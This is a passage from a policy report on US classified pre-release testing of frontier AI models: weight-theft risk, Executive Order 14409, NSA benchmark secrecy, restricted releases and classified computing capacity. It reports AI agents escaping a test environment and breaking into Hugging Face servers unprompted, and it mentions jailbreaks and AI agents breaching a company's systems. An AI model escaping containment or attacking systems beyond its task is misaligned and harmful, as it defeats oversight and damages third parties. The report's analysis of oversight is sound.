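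For now, confidential computing is better as extra protection for a government's copy of the weights than as a replacement for trusting the government. It would make theft harder for a dishonest administrator who had no unsupervised physical access to the hardware. Security officers may still object to a machine whose memory they can't inspect.

### Whether a classified site is safer

Two cyberattacks provide some evidence of how well NNSA's own networks are protected. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which thousands of organisations used to manage their networks. The Energy Department found the code on its systems, including NNSA's, and said it had affected only business networks. In July 2025, attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, also affected NNSA. Microsoft attributed some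 of the attacks to Chinese state hackers. The department said very few of its systems were affected, and journalists reported no sign that the attackers had obtained classified information.

Both intrusions reached unclassified networks, which is a reason to keep weights on a separate classified one. They also show that the organisation guarding the weights would not be exceptionally good at everyday computer security. The public record probably understates attacks on classified networks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

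Insiders have caused the worst known losses from classified systems. In 2016 the CIA programmer Joshua Schulte copied the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. The agency found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing them. Its internal review estimated that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range was so wide because the CIA had not properly monitored activity on the network. Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on portable drives.

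A frontier model's weights would fit well within that range. The CIA had an air gap, guards and clearances, but lacked the logs and drive controls that might have caught a lone employee. In the same year, investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified, from Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking material home for two decades.

Some other famous leaks are less relevant. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard who was arrested in 2023, photographed many of the secret documents he posted online, but nobody could copy a model's trillion numbers that way.

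On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A recording of executives could reveal plans or algorithmic insights, but it would not contain model weights.

The same month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' details but no weights or source code, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. As in the NNSA breach, the attackers got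 in through a supplier's software and reached office systems, but apparently not the most valuable material.

Neither Anthropic's break-in nor NNSA's proves much about the network that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, whereas classified networks have suffered several famous losses. This is weak evidence that developers have better security, because governments have been keeping digital secrets for much longer and have given far more people access to them. A company that can't keep out a state may also fail to notice that the state has broken in.

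A well-run classified site probably protects model weights from remote hackers better than a developer does, because the site has no internet connection and the developer's business depends on one. It may also be somewhat safer against planted employees. The record does not show that it is safer against a trusted insider, and a site with poor monitoring or drive controls could easily be worse.

### The risk added by a second copy

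Storing a copy of the weights at a government facility adds to the risk of theft if the developer keeps its own copy, even if the facility is more secure than the developer. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and a 2% chance of stealing them from the government. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%.

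The government site in this example is more than twice as safe as the developer, but using it raises the total risk of theft by 1.9 percentage points because a thief needs only one of the two copies. These figures are invented, but a second copy adds risk at any site where the chance of theft is above zero. RAND lists less secure extra copies among its 38 attack routes and warns that good security elsewhere does not make up for them.

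The time a copy exists matters a great deal:

| Copies | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer only | 5.0% |
| Developer, and one government site for 30 days | 5.2% |
| Developer, and one government site all year | 6.9% |
| Developer, and three government sites all year | 10.6% |

The 30-day figure holds only if the risk is the same every day and staff destroy the copy. Delivery and installation are probably more dangerous than an average day, so the actual reduction in risk would be smaller. Even so, prompt destruction looks like one of the cheapest protections available.

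The risks may not be independent either. A spy agency with a zero-day in software that both places use could steal the weights from both, in which case the second copy would add less risk because the thief would have succeeded anyway. The total would stay at 5% if every theft from the government happened in a year when thieves also robbed the developer, and it would be 7% if the thefts never happened in the same year. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible total in this example.

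Officials could offset the added risk of a second copy by helping the developer improve its security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should treat the security of AI companies as its own responsibility. If advice or intelligence that came with the test cut the developer's yearly risk from 5% to about 3.1%, having two copies would be no more dangerous than having one was before. But the government could offer the same help without taking a copy.

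Model leaks from before 2025 also suggest that extra copies are a problem. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and someone soon posted the weights online. Mistral, a French developer, blamed a leak in early 2024 on an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the weights apparently leaked through a recipient the developer had trusted. However, both recipients were far less secure than a weapons laboratory, and both models were less sensitive than a frontier model with its safeguards removed.

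The added risk may be worth taking, because a test that finds a dangerous ability before release could prevent far more harm than a 1.9-point increase in the risk of theft would be expected to cause. But a second copy adds risk without benefit if testers can learn the same thing from a model on the developer's servers. A second copy makes the most sense when the test questions are too secret to leave government control.

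### What Executive Order 14409 promises developers

The executive order of June 2026 sets terms for developers to give the government access to their most capable hacking models before release. The text in the Federal Register makes that access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. It also requires intellectual property protection and rules on how officials may use the model and what they may disclose.

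The list covers most of what a developer would ask for, and including insider risk is sensible given the history of leaks. But the order doesn't define these terms, set a security level, require two-person control or specify whether the government gets the weights. "Access" could mean an account on the developer's servers, which would remove much of the risk described above.

The order allows up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. It doesn't state whether the government must then destroy any copy it holds, or who would check. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the developer about a suspected theft, though even a few hours' warning could help the company limit the damage.

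A developer could not enforce the promises in court under the order alone, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The developer would need a separate agreement with specific terms. No such agreement is public, so outsiders can't tell whether developers have negotiated stronger protections or accepted the order's general wording.

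## The 2026 pre-release testing programme and its secrecy

During the first two years of classified AI model testing in the United States, agencies made separate arrangements with companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a standing programme in which the NSA judges how good a company's unreleased model is at hacking. Officials have shared the programme's rules only with the participating companies, although they admit the rules are not classified.

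### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden made the first attempt to organise the work in October 2024, in a national security memorandum. The memorandum (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2024) put the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in charge of voluntary unclassified tests on every subject except nuclear risk. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop fast classified tests of whether a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, working mainly through NNSA, had the same time to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

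NNSA received the most detailed instructions. It was to maintain computers that could run tests using Restricted Data, write automated tests and keep them up to date, and build a way for experts to question models by hand. It also had to prepare the legal and technical means of bringing in a company's model quickly. After a model arrived, NNSA had 30 days to finish a first evaluation. Testers were to try the ordinary model and, where appropriate, a version with extra training that might make it more capable.

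The Energy Department had to report its findings to the president at least once a year and recommend any corrective action. Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. For chemical and biological weapons, Biden asked only for a pilot project and a plan for future classified tests.

President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier document and its accompanying guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

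The public text of the new memorandum is mostly about using AI and has no equivalent of NNSA's detailed instructions. It calls for a plan for an "AI test range" within 90 days and standard test methods from the NSA and other agencies within 120 days. These would mainly help agencies decide whether a model is reliable enough to use. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, could assign tests that the public text leaves out.

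NNSA has therefore lost its public presidential instruction to test models, but it may not need one, because it was already testing Claude when Biden signed the memorandum. The new document requires agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year for several purposes, including testing.

### The taskforce and the company agreements

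The TRAINS Taskforce, which includes ten national laboratories, grew out of the 2024 memorandum. According to NIST, its members agreed to lend specialists and equipment, develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military power. The laboratories are valuable partners because they already have cleared scientists and accredited computers, which a civilian standards institute would struggle to assemble alone.

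NIST's latest count of the taskforce's members dates from 4 May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum on which the taskforce was based. The new memorandum does not mention the taskforce.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not say how many of these evaluations took place in classified environments, or how many different models they covered.

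The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 did not provide for public reporting on the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. They also left out other leading developers, a gap that the May agreements partly closed.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Pressure for government review grew quickly. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models before release as regulators vet new drugs, according to Just Security. In May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. TNW reported that a proposed mandatory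 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day window.

Trump signed the final version on 2 June. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the development of a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on passes the threshold. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
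3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model for that reason, although CAISI or a national laboratory could still test it under a separate agreement.

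The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner release and the public release, so the public might get the model a week later or the following spring.

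The director of the NSA makes the key decision after consulting other officials, but the order is ambiguous about what that decision is. The preceding sentence in the order is about setting the threshold, so the director might decide only what the threshold is. Most accounts, including DiMolfetta's, interpret the order to mean that the director also decides which models have crossed it.

Part (c) of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as a source of such power, but another department could still restrict a model under another law. The president may have given up little by including this limit. Just Security argues in a separate article that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and the order cites no such authority.

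A developer cannot opt out of the label, though it can decline to hand over a model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label, according to Breaking Defense. The NSA needs access to a model to test it, so in practice a developer that refuses to cooperate could avoid a classified test until release, when NSA staff could presumably open an ordinary account.

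### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary tests were ready. The official did not immediately explain how the government would measure a model or report its results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Asked about the framework that sets out the terms, an official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the remark from Axios. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner.

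The companies know much more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the participants that see the details. It's sensible to consult the companies that will have to use the process, but they are also the ones under review, and nobody outside the arrangement can see which of their edits the White House accepted. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that small developers may not know when the framework applies to them.

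One rule did become public. The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. That same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

The exclusion covers open-weight models, for which testing before release is most useful. If officials find a problem with a closed model after release, the developer can change its filters or switch it off, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Open-weight models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, which makes testing them less urgent, but a developer could close that gap in capability with a single release.

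Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to many companies. As DiMolfetta explains, access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy in a government environment, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had yet supplied a model through the new programme, so his remark is poor evidence that the NSA already had the access it wanted.

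### What happened to models in 2026

The government restricted two companies' models in June, before the framework existed. Neither case shows that a model failed a classified test.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to a senators' letter quoted by CyberScoop. The shutdown came 90 minutes after the directive, according to Protect Democracy's complaint.

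The department relied on export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. It cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The senators wrote that officials later described this as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively attributes the finding to a report from Amazon, and says the decision did not follow a formal test or an agreed threshold. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard can be bypassed, but it doesn't measure how much damage the model could do, which is the purpose of the classified benchmark.

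Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners they had selected, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. The legal basis for the controls was shaky. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release it openly. The administration approved a wider launch in early July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials may have tested GPT-5.6 before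 making their request, but OpenAI mentioned only a preview, and nobody has published a test result.

There may have been more cases since. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several models. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. This is the best evidence that the NSA's reviews have consequences. But VandeHei does not name the models, give reasons, or say whether the reviews took place under the August framework. "Pulled back" could also include Fable and Mythos in June, so the number of new cases is unknown.

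The same article describes a government request about companies' research rather than a model's test results. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that research, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused it.

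| Government action | Known or reported reason | Public evidence of a classified test |
|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | A security concern, later described as a jailbreak | None |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, late June | Not published | None, though officials had a preview |
| Several models rejected or pulled back, reported in December | Not published | Reports of NSA scrutiny, but no results |
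| Request to pause work on encryption | The companies' own accounts of their progress | Not a test of a model |

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had yet another cause, a dispute over contract terms. Counting all these events as failed tests would greatly overstate what the testing programme has found. Readers could also underestimate its findings, because a classified test result could be the reason for a restriction that officials explained in some other way or not at all.

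### The charge of licensing in all but name

Critics with different politics have described the result as a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI agreed to its limited launch with that threat in mind. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Third Way, a centrist group that wants mandatory checks, wrote that a standing government veto over releases "is already the status quo".

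Under an ordinary licence, a company needs permission before it sells something, and the government can punish it for selling without permission. Executive Order 14409 creates neither the requirement nor the penalty. The June events come closer to licensing, because OpenAI waited for approval and the Commerce Department showed that it could shut down a rival's product in an afternoon.

OpenAI may still have had its own reasons to comply. The company was working closely with the government and would not have wanted to be blamed for a serious cyberattack. Developers also sometimes hold models back voluntarily. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview that spring because it thought the model was too dangerous for general use.

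If a developer refused a request and released its model anyway, the consequences would show whether the programme is voluntary. Without such a case, the evidence supports only the narrower charge that the government has used pressure and an unrelated law to control particular releases, without public rules about when it will do so. If VandeHei is right that officials have rejected models outright, "voluntary" is a poor description of the programme.

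The opposite criticism is that the programme is too weak. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or reviews were too short to find the risks. Just Security's article on the drafting of the order calls the government benchmark a sound basis but says the administration weakened it by being unwilling to make the review binding. Both criticisms can be true, because officials can intimidate companies that depend on government goodwill without having a lawful way to compel other companies to comply.

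### The senators' letter and the lawsuit

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on 3 August. They accepted that the government could not be passive about hacking by AI, but complained about unpredictability. They asked how officials would decide that a model was a risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

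The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argue that clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Without such standards, businesses might turn to Chinese open-weight models, which the US government can't switch off. The Fable shutdown makes that risk plausible, because customers lost an important product with almost no warning.

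Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal offices on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It is seeking the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It says it is not seeking the classified benchmark or its threshold.

That choice makes the lawsuit a useful test of the government's position, because officials can't respond by citing the danger of revealing test questions. They may still be able to rely on the Act's exemptions for companies' confidential business information and for some internal deliberations, either of which could cover parts of the framework. They would find it harder to justify withholding a blank copy of the terms that every participant receives.

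The complaint also compares the government's secret testing with the public response to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and on the same day two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Protect Democracy argues that the field learns from such openness, and that outside experts can't tell whether the government's process checks for the same behaviour.

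The comparison is only partly fair. A company can fix the weaknesses behind an incident before it publishes a report, but a benchmark has to work again on the next model, and publishing its questions could ruin it. The group is right, though, about the gap in public knowledge. A test of hacking ability measures whether a model can break into a computer when told to. The agents in July did so without being told, and a benchmark of ability alone would not reveal that tendency.

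### The defence of secrecy

There is a good case for classifying the benchmark. Its tasks may include unfixed software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses against other countries. A developer who knew the exact threshold might also train a model to score just below it. Some critics accept most of this. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours less regulation, agrees that evaluations should not release information that could help attackers.

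VandeHei defends discretion more generally. Officials and companies kept their discussions about encryption private for months, then warned the public and published guidance on stronger methods. He calls this smart, proactive thinking. An early announcement could have encouraged other countries to pursue the same mathematics before anyone had begun to replace vulnerable systems. This argument supports temporary secrecy about a particular danger, but has little to do with permanent secrecy about who may review a model and for how long.

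The White House has not fully defended withholding the framework. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether officials wanted to protect national security, avoid outside criticism or do something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling". The government could publish its own rules and still keep companies' plans private, which might encourage companies to speak more frankly.

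Secrecy also exposes the government to suspicion. Cato points out that when a model passes, people may suspect cronyism or wonder whether evaluators missed a serious flaw. When officials restrict a model, people may suspect a grudge. The administration has had a long dispute with Anthropic, so it would have trouble disproving that suspicion even if its reasons were good.

The government also published fewer test results in 2026. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and complained that the centre had no permanent leader (Khanna 2026). CAISI apparently did not stop publishing entirely, because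 NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in June. But its results were the main unclassified check on what the government was finding, and any loss of them makes the classified programme harder to judge.

### The NSA as author and judge

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director decides which models are covered. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects to giving one agency both roles. An agency that makes a mistake in designing a test is unlikely to notice it when applying the test, and nobody outside has the access to correct it. The mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

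The proposal slightly overstates the NSA's control. The Treasury and CISA share formal responsibility for the benchmark, and the director has to consult several officials before deciding. But those officials can't veto the decision, and the Treasury has no comparable expertise in hacking. The other agencies would probably defer to the NSA on technical questions.

The best argument for accepting this is VandeHei's claim that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to red-team the top models for such dangers. If that is true, separating the two jobs might give one of them to a less capable agency. His argument applies to hacking and encryption but not to nuclear weapons, which NNSA knows far more about. The benchmark, however, covers only hacking.

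The NSA also has its own uses for the models it evaluates. According to a New York Times report relayed by DiMolfetta, it already uses versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Because the agency breaks into foreign computers, it might want a month of exclusive access to a powerful new model, and might prefer that its targets not get the same model to repair their systems. Tech Policy Press criticises the choice of an intelligence agency as evaluator because its secrecy harms public trust.

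The order provides for rules on how the government may use the models it receives. Those rules could forbid or allow the NSA to use a test copy for espionage. They are presumably in the unpublished framework or in agreements with the companies, which is a good reason to publish at least the rules themselves.

### The proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would put a federally funded research and development centre between the developer and the NSA. These centres are non-profit institutions that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The four candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four already do classified work on computing or cybersecurity and have secure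 sites.

The agencies named in the order would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centres, and the developer would give that centre access. The centre's staff would run the tests in an isolated environment and keep full logs. They would then write a classified report stating, for each standard, whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell below it or was "undetermined". The NSA director would still make the final decision.

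The middle category is a good idea because it lets assessors report an uncertain result, which would give them a reason to repeat the test. Forcing them to choose might give a false impression of precision. Suppose the benchmark has 100 separate tasks and a model must complete 50 to pass the threshold. A model with an even chance on each task would score between 40 and 60 in about 95% of runs, so whether it passed on a single run would be mostly luck.

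The centres' other advantage is that AI developers don't pay them. Their contracts limit outside work, so a company could not easily reward a favourable result. The written report would also matter, because a director who overruled it would leave a record that an inspector general or a congressional committee could later examine.

However, the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal notes that the sponsors of all four are agencies responsible for carrying out the order. A centre that repeatedly embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. The assessors would also apply a benchmark that the NSA had helped write, so they could catch mistakes in how a test was run but might have no authority to report that it measured the wrong thing. Letting them comment formally on the benchmark would fix much of that problem.

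The proposal's main model is FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service's security and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's requirements are public, so a cloud company knows what it has to do and can argue that an assessor has misread a rule. Under the proposal, however, an AI developer would be judged twice against a standard it couldn't see, and the second opinion would also be classified.

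Another objection is that adding an organisation takes time, because contracts, access and the handover of results must all fit within a 30-day window. According to the proposal, coordination would take longer but the delay would be manageable, and the first year would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million. If a centre needed its own copy of the model, someone could also steal the weights from there.

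The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different plan that relied on private assessors, suggested that a government-run system could be faster and more independent while there were only about five frontier developers. That makes sense for routine tests. An outside centre might be most useful for checking a sample of them, particularly close results and cases in which officials want to restrict a model. Two teams could test the same model without seeing each other's scores, and a large disagreement would show that the benchmark was less reliable than it appeared from either report alone.

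### What the government could publish

Older rules for sensitive technology show that a government can publish a threshold and keep its methods secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls on encryption long specified the key length that brought a product under the rules. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the NSA broke codes.

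The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, often with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better methods produce the same ability with less computing, and further training can make a model much better at hacking with little extra computing. The threshold would work as a public trigger for a review, but the result would depend on the classified benchmark.

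Most of what the critics want to know would be of little use to an attacker:

| Information | What an attacker would gain from it |
|---|---|
| The framework's text and each agency's role | Almost nothing |
| The general kinds of hacking ability that count | Very little |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Very little, if the partners' names stay private |
| The number, length and outcomes of reviews each year | Very little |
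| The reason for a restriction, in general terms | Usually little, once the developer has fixed the problem |
| Each model's score and the exact threshold | A ranking of the models most worth stealing |
| Test questions, targets and methods | Direct help with attacks, or with cheating on the test |

De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access as trusted partners, with no published criteria for joining them. A bank on the list can find and repair weaknesses weeks before a competitor that is not. Publishing the criteria would let a rural hospital or a small power company apply, and would make favouritism easier to spot.

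De Mooy also wants each review to have a deadline. Once it passed, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the testers had too few staff to finish in time. Officials could reduce that risk by announcing in advance that they could extend a review once, for a fixed period, and would have to tell Congress whenever they did.

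The most useful addition would be a stated reason for every restriction. Officials could choose from a short public list of reasons, such as a classified test result, a reported jailbreak, a risk of foreign access or a contract dispute. Anthropic's customers would then have known in June whether the problem was a dangerous model, a faulty filter or a political quarrel.

The government could let others check that it applies the same secret standard to every company. Before a round of tests, the NSA could combine the benchmark, the threshold and a long random number in one file, then publish the file's hash. The hash would not reveal the contents, and the random number would stop anyone from finding the threshold by trial and error. A cleared inspector could later recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the benchmark or the threshold between one company's test and the next.

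## How much classified testing capacity exists

A classified test needs an accredited room, an accredited computer that can run the model, cleared people who know how to test it, and a set of secret questions or tasks. The scarcest of these limits how many tests the government can run. The limit is probably computers for hacking tests, which software can mostly grade, and probably people for weapons tests, because experts have to read the answers.

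There appears to be no public count of classified sites that can run a frontier model. At least three have run a leading model of its day: Venado at Los Alamos, the Amazon cloud that NNSA apparently used for Claude, and Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, where the company installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. The total is probably no more than a few dozen, because four companies dominate the market for classified clouds, NNSA has three weapons laboratories, and few other agencies need so much computing. But the intelligence agencies could easily have machines that outsiders don't know about.

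### Rooms

Federal agencies have more than 10,000 SCIFs, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Real Property* (2024). That number is a poor guide to testing capacity, because a SCIF can be one person's office, a conference room, a document store or part of a ship.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, keeps a central list of sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) so that agencies can share rooms and find replacements after a disaster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the list incomplete, and ODNI agreed. Agencies have 30 days to report a new or altered SCIF, but by May 2025 ODNI had not shown GAO that they were doing so on time. Even a complete list might not show how much testing capacity exists. It includes each room's type, location and accreditation date, and some agencies'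 own databases add the number of seats, phones or terminals. GAO mentions no entry for electrical power or cooling, which determine whether a room can hold AI chips.

Testers can work from a terminal in an ordinary SCIF, connected over a classified network to chips in a data centre elsewhere. Some tests may not need a SCIF, because the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) requires one only for compartmented intelligence, not for other Secret or Top Secret information. Testers can also borrow another agency's SCIF, since intelligence agencies must accept one another's accreditation unless the SCIF has a waiver from the standards.

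Companies have thousands more secure sites. k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program* reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems in industry, so at least 7,000 of those facilities must have no classified system of their own.

A new SCIF costs about $500 per square foot to build if it is large and often more than $1,000 if it is small or complex, according to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026). At $1,000 per square foot, a 2,000-square-foot test room would cost about $2 million, which is less than the price of one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips.

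Security during construction accounts for much of the added cost of building a secure facility. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates the added costs for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a military headquarters. Special construction adds $202 per square foot to the ordinary cost of the building, and security during the work adds another $227, for a total of about $3.2 million. Shielding against stray radio signals would add roughly $200 more per square foot. The guidance expired in 2014 and prices have risen since, but builders still need cleared workers and constant supervision.

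No official average for SCIF construction time appears to be public, but Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs, says even the smallest project very rarely takes less than six months. An agency that learns of a dangerous model a month before its release would therefore have to borrow a SCIF. It could probably find one, since so many are already accredited.

### Computers in use

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is probably the largest publicly known classified machine that could run frontier models. It has 44,544 AMD accelerators with 128 gigabytes of memory each, enough in principle for more than 3,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model described earlier. But NNSA built it to simulate nuclear weapons, and weapons scientists would have to give up time on it for AI testing. A developer with software written for Nvidia or Google chips would also have to adapt it. Venado, where OpenAI's model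 already runs, has about a seventeenth as many accelerators.

The military has had far less capacity. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Central Command's chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Together the chips have 2,240 gigabytes of memory, enough to run one copy of the same trillion-parameter model comfortably, or two with very little working memory.

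The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, concludes that classified AI computing "barely exists". That is too strong if El Capitan counts, but it may be fair if only machines that agencies can devote to AI count.

Intelligence agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's clouds, and the number of accelerators in those clouds is secret. The best account of the chip shortage is a New York Times story from May, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). According to the story, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies had been hampered in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified clouds because they lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions needed. Anthropic's Mythos could also run on the previous generation of chips.

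The story relies on unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman complained of leaks and "unverified claims" but declined to discuss the shortage. If the officials are right, the NSA was struggling to test one leading developer's newest models in its own classified environment weeks before the president gave the agency the central role in pre-release testing. The NSA could have tested them on an unclassified network instead, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

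### Computers promised or proposed

The White House has approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. As of May, Congress had not yet approved the money, so the administration was also moving $800 million from other programmes to get computing capacity sooner. Assuming each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building, power and networking, $800 million would buy about 16,000 chips and $9 billion about 180,000. Classified construction probably costs more than this assumes. Analysts would also use many of the chips for ordinary intelligence work.

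More money would not end the shortage quickly, because Grace Blackwell chips need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, and companies can't rapidly convert an ordinary data centre for classified work.

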